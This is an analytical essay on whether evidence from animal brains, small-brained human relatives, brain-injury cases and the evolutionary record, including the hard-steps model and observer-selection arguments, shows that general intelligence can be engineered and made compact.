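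### A raven, a monkey, a chimpanzee and a person

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons per gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | About 155 million |
| Squirrel monkey | 30 g | 3.2 billion | About 105 million |
| Chimpanzee | About 390 g | About 29 billion (estimate) | About 75 million |
| Human | About 1,500 g | 86 billion | About 57 million |

The raven's numbers come from Olkowicz and colleagues. The chimpanzee's neuron total is an estimate based on chimpanzees having about a third as many neurons as humans. The human row uses the four men's brains behind the usual figure of 86 billion neurons. Those brains were a little heavier than average.

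A raven has nearly three times as many neurons per gram of brain as a person. At that density, a brain with the human count of 86 billion neurons would weigh about 560 grams. No such brain exists, and Kverková and colleagues found that density generally falls as brains get larger, so a bird probably could not grow one that compact. Still, the figure suggests that living tissue could fit that many neurons into a smaller volume than the human brain does.

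Whole-brain totals can also mislead because they include the densely packed cerebellum, which probably contributes to thought as well as movement. In people, it holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Birds divide their neurons differently. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reanalysed the data from Olkowicz and colleagues and found 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. The squirrel monkey in the table has a billion more neurons overall than the raven but a similar number in the pallium (about 1.3 billion, compared with 1.2 billion).

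Neurons may also differ in how much they contribute to a brain's capacity. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents* examined the main excitatory neurons in the part of the cortex that first receives visual signals. In rodents with larger brains, these cells were bigger and had more branches and spines. In primates, they changed relatively little with brain size. A large rodent neuron may therefore combine more inputs than a small primate one, so counting neurons may exaggerate the primate's advantage. Kverková and colleagues say that capacity depends on the connections between neurons, the distance between them and the speed of their signals, as well as their number. Researchers use neuron number because they can measure it in hundreds of species.

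Some evidence suggests that the number of neurons still matters. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium also tended to invent more new behaviours. This is a correlation within birds, so it does not settle whether a billion neurons in a bird can do the same work as a billion in a monkey.

### Do equal neuron counts give equal intelligence?

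AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to test directly whether the layout of the primate brain is special by comparing primates and birds with similar numbers of neurons. If the primates were much more intelligent, their layout would look special. If the two were about equally intelligent, at least two layouts would work. Tegan McCaslin, who did the research, compared the squirrel monkey (3.2 billion neurons) with the blue-and-yellow macaw (3.1 billion), and the owl monkey (1.5 billion) with the grey parrot (1.6 billion). The bird's brain was lighter in both pairs. The grey parrot's weighed 8.8 grams, compared with 15.7 grams for the owl monkey's.

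No common set of laboratory tests covers these species, so McCaslin collected published reports of how they and their close relatives behave in the wild. She summarised their tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social life, and care of young, and removed clues to which animals were birds where she could. Workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed and how much evidence of intelligence each category provided. The final analysis used ratings from 77 people who had understood the instructions.

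When the ratings were weighted by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher than the two with fewer. Neither birds nor primates scored higher as a group. The participants rated birds slightly higher on social life and primates slightly higher on navigation and shelter. An earlier panel of six people, mostly AI researchers and forecasters, ranked the owl monkey last and the squirrel monkey just ahead of the macaw.

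The advantage for larger brains depends heavily on tool use. The squirrel monkey and the macaw led by more than three and a half points in that category, while no other gap between two animals exceeded one and a half. McCaslin found no reports of tool use by wild owl monkeys or grey parrots and scored it as absent, although captive grey parrots do use tools. The advantage mostly disappears in the other categories, and the owl monkey scored well above the macaw on navigation and shelter.

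AI Impacts acknowledges most of the study's other weaknesses. The raters were not experts, and nobody has checked the method on species whose ranking is already known. Field researchers had studied squirrel monkeys more than the other species, and much of the grey parrot material came from a single author. A twofold difference in neurons is also close to the smallest that reliably shows up in laboratory comparisons of primates. The pairs were matched on total neurons, but parrots have a larger share of theirs in the pallium. If the relevant abilities depend mainly on the pallium, the birds had an advantage despite the matching.

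So the survey is weak evidence that birds and primates get similar results from similar numbers of neurons. It is somewhat better evidence against a very large primate advantage, which might have shown up despite this much noise. The behavioural experiments on corvids also support this conclusion.

### What can a million neurons do?

A bee's brain has about a million neurons, roughly one two-thousandth as many as a raven's, in about a cubic millimetre. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that a brain of this size usually permits fast and interesting but "stereotyped" behaviour, giving the bee as his example. That view was reasonable at the time, but later experiments make it hard to defend.

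In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for a drop of sugar water, which is unlike anything they do when foraging. Some bees watched a trained bee do it, some saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet, and others found the ball already in place beside the reward. Those that had watched another bee learned best. The trained bees always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the nearer two in place during training. When all the balls were free to move, most of the observers rolled the nearest one. Many also succeeded with a ball of a different colour.

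The observer bees did not copy the movements they had seen. They may have understood the goal and found an easier way to reach it. A simpler interpretation is that watching taught them that balls matter and that the reward comes when a ball is in the centre. A bee that starts with whatever is closest would then pick the nearest ball. Under either interpretation, the bees learned to use a new kind of object in their foraging after a few demonstrations.

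In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a harder problem. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab aside and then push a red tab to turn a lid. The first push earned no reward. Bees that had access to the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Five of 15 other bees then learned the full sequence by foraging beside a demonstrator, without ever getting the extra reward.

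The title slightly overstates the result, because a few colonies failing for 24 days does not show that no bee could ever find the solution. People also supplied the original solution by breaking the task into rewarded steps. The experiment does show that a bee can learn from another bee a skill it seems very unlikely to discover for itself.

Honeybees can also learn a simple abstract rule. Martin Giurfa and colleagues (2001) trained them to enter a maze past one colour and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees later applied the rule to patterns and transferred it between colours and smells.

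Nobody has shown a bee doing what the ravens did with tools and tokens, which was to choose an item that would be useful hours later in a different situation. The bee experiments generally involve one apparatus, one reward and a lot of preliminary training. They do not establish that a million neurons are enough for general intelligence, although insects do more than run a few fixed routines. Nobody could have worked out which particular abilities a bee has from its neuron count alone.

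### Small-brained human relatives

*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and stood about a metre tall. Its best-preserved skull held a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, a little larger than a typical chimpanzee's and less than a third of the modern human average. If its neuron count scaled with brain size as in other primates, it had something like 30 billion neurons. The bones from Liang Bua cave are about 60,000 to 100,000 years old, and the same deposits contain stone tools and the remains of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants.

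In 2004, the discoverers described fairly sophisticated tools and suggested that this species might have hunted young *Stegodon* and used fire. Some critics replied that such a small brain could not have produced this behaviour, so the skull belonged to a modern person with a growth disorder. Most specialists now reject that diagnosis on anatomical grounds. The claims about behaviour have also become more modest. Later work at the cave revised the dates and linked the evidence of fire to modern humans, who arrived afterwards. The remaining evidence is simple flaked tools and butchered bones, and cut marks alone cannot show whether the animals were hunted or found dead.

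Making sharp flakes is still more than wild chimpanzees are known to do on purpose. Toolmakers on Flores had been using similar methods for hundreds of thousands of years. To keep a tradition that stable, each generation must learn from the last, but it need not invent much.

*Homo naledi*, found in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa, had a brain of about 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. It lived roughly 300,000 years ago, when much larger-brained humans also lived in Africa. Lee Berger and colleagues argued in 2023 that it buried its dead and engraved the cave walls, but other researchers sharply dispute this. If Berger and colleagues are right, a brain well under half the modern size was enough for behaviour that archaeologists usually associate with symbolic thought.

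The first reviewers of those papers found the evidence inadequate. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues published a rebuttal the same year, arguing that Berger's team had not shown that anyone dug the supposed graves, and that natural processes could have produced the marks on the wall. Nobody has dated the marks, and later visitors could have made some of them. Berger's team has since published a longer case for burial, but the dispute continues. Deliberate disposal of bodies is a serious possible explanation for the number of skeletons deep in a cave that is very hard to enter. Burial and engraving are much stronger claims, and at present they are too uncertain to support a conclusion about brain size.

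Together, the fossils make it fairly likely that a brain close in size to a chimpanzee's can support a stone tool tradition. They give no good evidence of language or anything like modern technology. A small brain may also have been organised in a human way, since casts of the inside of *Homo naledi* skulls show some folds in the frontal lobe that look more like ours than like an ape's.

### Living with half a cortex

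Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing one cerebral hemisphere or cutting its connections to the rest of the brain. Many of these children learn to talk and read, go to school, and sometimes hold a job as adults. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had undergone the operation as children and whose language and intellectual abilities were largely intact. Their remaining hemispheres had the usual networks of regions that become active together, but the links between networks were stronger than in people with two hemispheres.

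The operation typically leaves people with one weak hand and no sight in half of their visual field, and on average patients score well below the general population on intelligence tests. Some of that deficit comes from the epilepsy and the disease that caused it, so it is hard to say how much comes from the missing tissue. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested 40 patients on recognising words, which normally depends more on the left hemisphere, and faces, which normally depends more on the right. On average, the patients were right more than 80% of the time whichever hemisphere they had kept, but they did worse than people with whole brains.

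The surgery affects at most half of the cortex's 16 billion neurons and leaves the cerebellum's 69 billion in place. By these figures, patients often described as living with half a brain lose about 9% of the brain's neurons, though about 40% of its mass. (Part of the cerebellum may shrink later because it has lost the cortex it was connected to.) The cases are good evidence that about 8 billion cortical neurons can support language and ordinary human reasoning, at least if the loss happens early in life. That is still several times the number in a raven's pallium.

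### The hydrocephalus cases

The most dramatic claims about small human brains concern hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the brain's cavities and presses the tissue against the skull. *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, a 1980 article in *Science* by the journalist Roger Lewin, described patients of John Lorber, a paediatrician at the University of Sheffield. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said that a scan showed a layer of brain about a millimetre thick, compared with a normal thickness of about 4.5 centimetres.

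Lorber never published the scans and measurements that would let others check this. The scanners of the 1970s produced coarse images, and a small error in thickness makes a large difference to the amount of tissue. If we treat the brain very roughly as a hollow ball with a radius of 8 centimetres, a shell 1 millimetre thick has a volume of about 80 cubic centimetres, and a shell 1 centimetre thick has about 700. A capable brain with only 80 cubic centimetres of tissue would be extraordinary, but 700 is about half the volume of a normal brain.

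Pressure also deforms brain tissue more readily than it destroys neurons. When fluid accumulates slowly, the brain has time to adjust, and much of the early damage is to the white matter. Nobody counted the neurons in the student's brain, so we can't tell from his case how few neurons a mathematician needs.

A better-documented patient is the French civil servant whom Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described in *The Lancet* in 2007. Doctors scanned him at the age of 44 because of mild weakness in one leg, and found that fluid filled most of the space inside his skull. He was married with two children and had a job. His IQ was 75, which is low but compatible with an independent life. The modern scans leave no doubt about his remarkable anatomy, but they show only how much space the tissue took up. The number of surviving neurons is again unknown. These cases are another reason not to use volume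 as a measure, but they provide very little evidence about the minimum number of neurons a capable brain needs.

### Moravec's hundred billion neurons

Moravec in effect proposed a minimum when he wrote that every organism whose behaviour is complex enough to indicate near-human intelligence has a nervous system of a hundred billion neurons. His figure holds up well as an estimate for people, given that it came three decades before the modern counts, but it does not hold up as a rule about animals.

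Several of his own examples fall below his figure. In the same essay he put some birds on an intellectual level with the highest mammals, and he singled out crows and ravens for outwitting people. A raven has 2.2 billion neurons, about one-fiftieth of his figure. He also listed the apes, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that people have about three times as many brain neurons as gorillas and orangutans, which puts those apes near 29 billion. Octopuses, another of his examples, have only about half a billion. The African elephant exceeds his figure, with about 257 billion, but almost all of these are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

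Another of Moravec's thresholds, a billion neurons for vision with images, is too high. The goldcrest finds insects among conifer needles with 164 million neurons in its entire brain.

Defining "near-human" strictly enough to exclude ravens and apes would save the rule, but the rule would then describe only one species. We can't tell from a single species which of its features are necessary. Humans have a large neuron count, but also a particular brain layout, a long childhood, language and hands, and any of these might matter more than the count.

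However, no animal with a small brain has shown anything like the range of a person, who can learn to cook, argue a legal case and repair an engine. Corvids and parrots match apes on many tests, but apes also fall far short of that range. No bird has a brain larger than a small monkey's, and AI Impacts notes that the bird layout may have an upper limit that nobody has seen because flight keeps birds small.

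Part of the human lead over other apes may come from what people learn from each other. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better on social learning and communication. At that age, most of a child's brain growth is complete, but the child has had very little schooling. The result therefore fits the idea that culture widens the gap later, but doesn't prove it, because human brains also go on developing for many years.

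Moravec suspected that people might not be the most intelligent animals individually, and credited human power largely to cultural evolution. History partly supports this, since people went from stone tools to spacecraft without any growth in the brain. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk or read as children do, so a learner evidently needs something in its own brain to acquire a culture. No one knows how many neurons that takes. The lowest number with good evidence comes from people who grew up with a single hemisphere, though their parents and teachers had both hemispheres.

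## Does repeated evolution show that general intelligence can be engineered?

Moravec thought that engineers had good reason to expect an intelligent machine fairly soon because intelligence had evolved separately in crows, octopuses and elephants. He developed the argument at Stanford University between 1976 and 1978. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that nature had invented high intelligence "not once, but several times", and concluded that high intelligence required no improbable leaps.

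He then argued that evolution and engineers face much the same problem. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so neither can try them all. Both have to settle small assemblies first and then combine them. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each could be any of ten kinds. There are 10²⁰ possible devices, but a designer who settles the parts five at a time compares only 400,000 options (four groups of 10⁵). The result usually has more parts than the best possible design and works less efficiently. Evolution also had to build everything out of amino acids, proteins and cells. If it produced intelligence several times under those limits, engineers should be able to do it too.

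Moravec concluded from this that if our technology cannot build something, we should not expect to find it in nature, and that if nature contains something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". Living cells contradict this rule as stated, because they were everywhere in 1978 and no laboratory could build one from simple chemicals. A weaker rule does hold, which is that a search with evolution's resources and luck could find anything that evolved. But engineers have much less time than evolution had, and nobody knows how much luck was involved.

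Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and people far surpassed them within a few decades of building the first aeroplanes. He thought the main obstacle to flight had been engines with too little power for their weight, and that the main obstacle to AI was too little computing power. He also estimated that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and about as long again to reach people. Electronics had gone from switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and would reach semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected "truly smart machines by 2010". Such machines had not arrived by then. Evenly spaced stages in evolution gave little reason to expect evenly spaced stages in electronics, but the rest of his argument does not depend on the date.

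Moravec went further and presumed that physics allows entities that do everything people do but are "vastly smaller and more efficient", and that evolution lacked the time and space to develop them. His account of staged design partly supports this, since it implies that evolved brains are larger than they need to be. But he also thought that unnecessary neurons waste an animal's energy, and that the circuits biologists had traced were efficient and clever. If so, most of the improvement would have to come from better materials or a different overall design.

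The argument contains three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a physical system can be generally intelligent. One person is enough to establish this, and evidence from crows adds nothing further. Whether living tissue does something that no artificial material could is a separate question. The second claim is that a search of practical length can find such a system, and the separate lineages are relevant to this one. The third claim, about small volume, needs its own evidence.

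### Evolved designs and engineered designs

John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, wrote a page of objections to an early draft. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he called it fallacious to argue that machines should use neural networks because animals do. Animal minds evolved, he wrote, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He added that nature had only recently produced a way of making improvements by design, evidently meaning people.

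Even if every intelligent animal has a feature, it does not follow that an intelligent machine needs it, because evolution can only reach designs through a long series of animals that survive and reproduce. If a neural network is the only workable design that such a series can reach, every intelligent animal will have one, even if an engineer could use many others. The same applies to the three-step circuit that birds and mammals share. Neural networks did turn out to work well in machines, but their presence in animals could not have guaranteed that.

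McCarthy's point does not block the inference from "it evolved" to "it is possible". Only the opposite claim, that evolution can reach designs that engineers cannot, would do that. If anything, his point supports Moravec's claim about smaller machines, because it allows for good designs that evolution could never have found.

He admitted that he may also have misread Moravec, and that Moravec was perhaps only comparing neurons with hormones, which evolved too. The later version of Moravec's essay does make that comparison. Neurons send their signals to more specific places than hormones do, so more signals fit in a given volume.

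The two men disagreed more about method than about whether AI would work. McCarthy shared "the general optimism" and thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. But he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be adequate, even with a billion times the processing power. He was asking how to find the right program, which the existence of animals doesn't directly show.

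### Why our own existence proves so little

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument in explicit steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

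Nobody in this debate disputes that human intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers' ability to match evolution has to come from other evidence. They focus on whether the fact that intelligence evolved shows that it was not hard to evolve.

They compare two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems can improve smoothly until they reach human level, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. Both cases involve an observation selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question.

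In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Finding sonar in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Finding intelligence here does not give us the same evidence, because we would find it here even if it were extremely hard to evolve.

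The physicist Brandon Carter had made the same point about the origin of life in 1983, and *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) presents it as a calculation. Carter held that people would see life on Earth whether life starts easily or only rarely, so the observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the observation therefore doesn't change the probability a person had assigned to either hypothesis.

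*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports an objection from Whitmire. He argues that we should judge evidence as it would have looked before anyone had it, and that life on Earth was more likely beforehand if life starts easily. This argument would be convincing if someone had picked out Earth in advance, but people single it out because they live here. The inhabitants of any other planet could make the same argument about theirs, however unlikely life was to start there.

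### Two rules for reasoning about observers

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

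The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is the group you count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. On tails, only 1% are. So the probability of heads is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

If you also accept the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, because you exist. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that your room is one of the first ten favours heads by the same factor. The two factors cancel, so the probability of heads is 50%.

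Shulman gives an example in which the second rule seems right, though it sounds strange. A radio station tosses a coin and phones one random number from the directory on heads, or 100 on tails. If your phone rings, tails is about 100 times as likely as heads, because tails gave you 100 times the chance of a call. People disagree about whether existing is like getting a call, since someone whose phone didn't ring can notice that it didn't, but someone who never existed can't notice anything.

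Under self-sampling, we can't infer how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that we have it, but we can make this kind of inference about other traits. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us, and then you learn that Earth has it. As with the coin, the probability that echolocation is common rises from 50% to 100/101. Every planet with observers like us has human-level intelligence, so for that trait both percentages would be 100 and the probability would stay at 50%.

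Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, this shifts the odds towards easy evolution by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the biological evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still be almost certain that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. It can't be too easy either, since humans appeared late in Earth's history and we see no aliens.

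It is suspicious that this rule draws so strong a conclusion from so little evidence. The rule also implies that anyone who gave a nonzero prior probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should now be certain that it does. People who accept these consequences don't need Moravec's evidence from crows, but everyone else has to rely on what animals show.

### What the other animals add

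At least one intelligent lineage had to evolve for anyone to be discussing this, but an observer could easily live on a planet where no animal outside its own ancestry was more intelligent than a clam. Octopuses have evolved learning, memory and some tool use in the 560 million years or more since the worm-like ancestor they share with us, and none of that was necessary for people to exist.

These abilities can therefore be treated like echolocation. Suppose, for illustration, that such a worm gives rise to a second clever lineage on 1% of the planets with observers if these abilities are hard to evolve, and on 100% if they are easy. Finding octopuses then favours the easy hypothesis by 100 to 1. The real percentages are unknown, but this evidence clearly favours the easy hypothesis.

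Shulman and Bostrom describe repeated evolution as ruling out ways that intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Someone who suspects that it was hard has to consider which abilities might have been the obstacle, such as complex learning, memory, tool use or language. When one of these also appears outside our own ancestry, it is less likely to have been the obstacle, and the person should become less confident that intelligence was hard to evolve. They should not rule it out, because language and other abilities that only humans have may still have been obstacles.

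### The hard-steps model

The timing of human evolution provides separate evidence. Carter noticed that a large fraction of the time available on Earth had passed before humans appeared, and asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if a planet stayed habitable forever. If the average were far shorter than a planet's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. If the two were about the same, that would be a coincidence, because he saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the life of a star. He concluded that the average is far longer than a planet's lifetime, which would mean that intelligence never appears on nearly all planets and tends to appear late on the few where it does.

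Carter attributed this to a small number of hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that would be improbable in the time available but could be expected with unlimited time. An easy step happens quickly enough to ignore.

The mathematics is short. If a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening per year, the chance that it has happened by time t is about λt. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!. The chance that they finish within the whole habitable window T is the same expression with T in place of t. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of finishing by t, given that they finish within T at all:

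(t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel, so on planets where intelligence evolves, the timing depends on the number of hard steps, not on how hard each one was.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) applied this to Earth, and Shulman and Bostrom quote its explanation. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. A typical successful burglar might take 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks take much less time than the others, but the three hard ones take similar times. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones. The time left over is also usually similar to the time spent on each hard lock.

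Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Shulman and Bostrom use an estimate that it will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as we did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 0.216, close to the 21% they quote from Hanson. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
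| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | About 3 in 10 billion |

The timing fits a handful of hard steps rather than hundreds, and Watson (2008) put the best estimate at about four. This matters for AI because the model makes it very unlikely that human intelligence needed hundreds of lucky inventions in the brain, one after another.

It also limits how many hard steps could be recent. If the emergence of people was the last of seven hard steps, the model places the other six at random times in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%, but the chance is about 55% for the 560 million years since the worm that was our last common ancestor with octopuses. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence about hard steps between that worm and the crow, the period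 for which the convergent animals are most informative.

The weakness is that the model allows one recent hard step. If the change from ape to human was that step, it could have been arbitrarily improbable, and the dates would look the same.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no improbable "hard steps" in the evolution of intelligent life. They surveyed published lists and found five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People suspect these steps were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

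An event can also seem unique because the other lineages that made the same step died out. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae had done something similar. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice. The first lineage to make a step may also prevent others from following, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Life may have prevented a second origin of life in this way, when it added oxygen to the atmosphere and destroyed the conditions in which it began.

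Mills and colleagues also attribute our late arrival to the environment. They estimate from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much oxygen for only about the last 400 million years, or roughly 9% of Earth's history. Carter could think of no reason why easy steps should have been so delayed, and a lack of oxygen is a good candidate. Mills and colleagues claim to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have falsified it.

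In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replies that Mills and colleagues leave a coincidence unexplained. The major steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time that remains for life on Earth. The hard-steps model predicts both. By Mills and colleagues' figures, the gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, and they agree that this makes the model more plausible. But I think the evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers have chosen candidates partly for their even spacing.

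Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position, keeping the hard steps but adding delays, such as the hundreds of millions of years between the first oxygen-producing bacteria and an oxygen-rich atmosphere. In the original model, the last of n steps in a window of length T happens on average at nT/(n + 1). With a total delay of Δ, this becomes (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). If people appeared 80% of the way through a window of 5.7 billion years, the original formula gives four steps. A delay of 1.5 billion years reduces that to between two and three.

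Astronomers may eventually help settle this. If there are no hard steps, many planets with life should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson expects such planets to be so rare that we will almost certainly not find one.

Much of this dispute concerns steps that don't matter for AI, such as photosynthesis and the cell nucleus, which nobody building a computer has to reinvent. The evolution of human intelligence does matter, and the two sides disagree about how hard it was. Watson counts it as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues reply, in effect, that most of the ingredients of human intelligence exist in other animals, and that our extinct relatives may have been evolving in the same direction before they died out. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026)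 focuses on symbolic language as the bottleneck. If that is right, engineers would still need a machine that could learn language, but they have an advantage that evolution lacked, because people have already invented language and written a great deal of it down.

### Where the luck could still be

Convergent evolution is good evidence only if the lineages were independent in the ways that matter, but they all inherited neurons. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes, which have evolved many times in very different forms. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and their development depends on some of the same genes, which were already present in a common ancestor. Similarly, some obscure feature of the nervous system in the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses may have been both essential to later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. Octopuses would then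 have benefited from the same luck as we did.

Lineages can also share luck that came later. If large brains became useful on land only after an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs, then crows, elephants and people all owe their brains partly to that event. Such luck seems less important to an engineer, who doesn't need an environment that favors large brains. Early neurons are more worrying, because something about how they work might be difficult to reproduce.

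Human intelligence could also have depended on a single lucky event that didn't affect the timing of evolution. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly and easily, but only a few kinds can evolve into anything like a human brain, and the first kind to appear takes over. Most planets would then get stuck with a kind that can't. On the others, evolution would proceed at the usual speed, so the hard-steps calculation wouldn't detect the role of luck.

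Even if the intelligence of crows and octopuses evolved easily, brains like theirs may not be a step toward general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to a chess program, which can beat any person at chess but is little help in building a general intelligence. I find this argument less persuasive for crows than for chess programs, because crows and ravens do well on a wide range of tasks that they did not evolve for. But no bird or octopus has shown anything close to the range of human abilities, and nobody knows whether one with a larger brain would.

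Human-level intelligence has only one known case, but a selection effect again weakens the evidence that it is hard to evolve. People have wiped out or outlived every other human species, and now occupy the niche that another toolmaking animal would need. If the first technological species usually does this, most such species will be alone, even if others could have evolved easily.

Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems, the worm may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, or there may be a hard step between animals like crows and people. If the worm's brain was the lucky development, engineers can study its descendants, whose nervous systems are available to dissect and copy. If the hard step came later, AI could reach the level of a chimpanzee and then stall for a long time, or an engineer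 might find the missing piece by chance and AI could progress from chimpanzee level to human level with little warning.

Something that was hard to evolve may still be fairly easy to copy. Even if it took evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets to produce the human brain, researchers now have billions of human brains to study. The selection effect undermines the claim that a blind search would probably find general intelligence much more than it undermines the claim that people who can study a working example will find it.

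### What would it cost to run evolution again?

A more literal version of the argument is that if evolution produced intelligence, a fast enough computer could produce it too by simulating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation this would take by counting neurons. They assume that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.

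Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS, a standard measure of computing speed) with a very simple model, and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. More detailed models cost up to 10,000 times more, and more abstract ones up to 1,000 times less. To fit a billion years of evolution into a single year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. (The lower figure looks like a slip. Even at one operation per second for each neuron, their inputs give 10³⁴.)

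The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. Computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would multiply it by only 10¹⁵.

An engineer could simulate evolution with far less computation by leaving out processes that did little to produce intelligence. Evolution also produced things like immune systems, kept generating mutations that had always been lethal, and selected for intelligence only when it happened to help animals survive and reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom say that removing such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range so wide that the size of the reduction is effectively unknown. Other requirements would increase the computation. Their estimate covers only brains, and the simulated animals would also need bodies and a world to live in. Using real robots would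 avoid simulating physics, but they would have to act in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years to repeat. And if intelligence was hard to evolve, simulating one planet would not be enough.

So evolution does not provide a practical method for engineering general intelligence. The case for finding it by search depends on having search methods much better than natural selection, and on starting from what evolution and human culture have already produced.

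### Does any of this show that it can be small?

The human brain shows that about 1.35 litres of matter can be generally intelligent. The selection effect doesn't weaken this evidence, because the brain is the same size however unlikely it was to evolve. But the evidence is about living tissue, so it doesn't show that an engineer could fit the same abilities into the same space with transistors. The number of times intelligence evolved has no bearing on whether that is possible.

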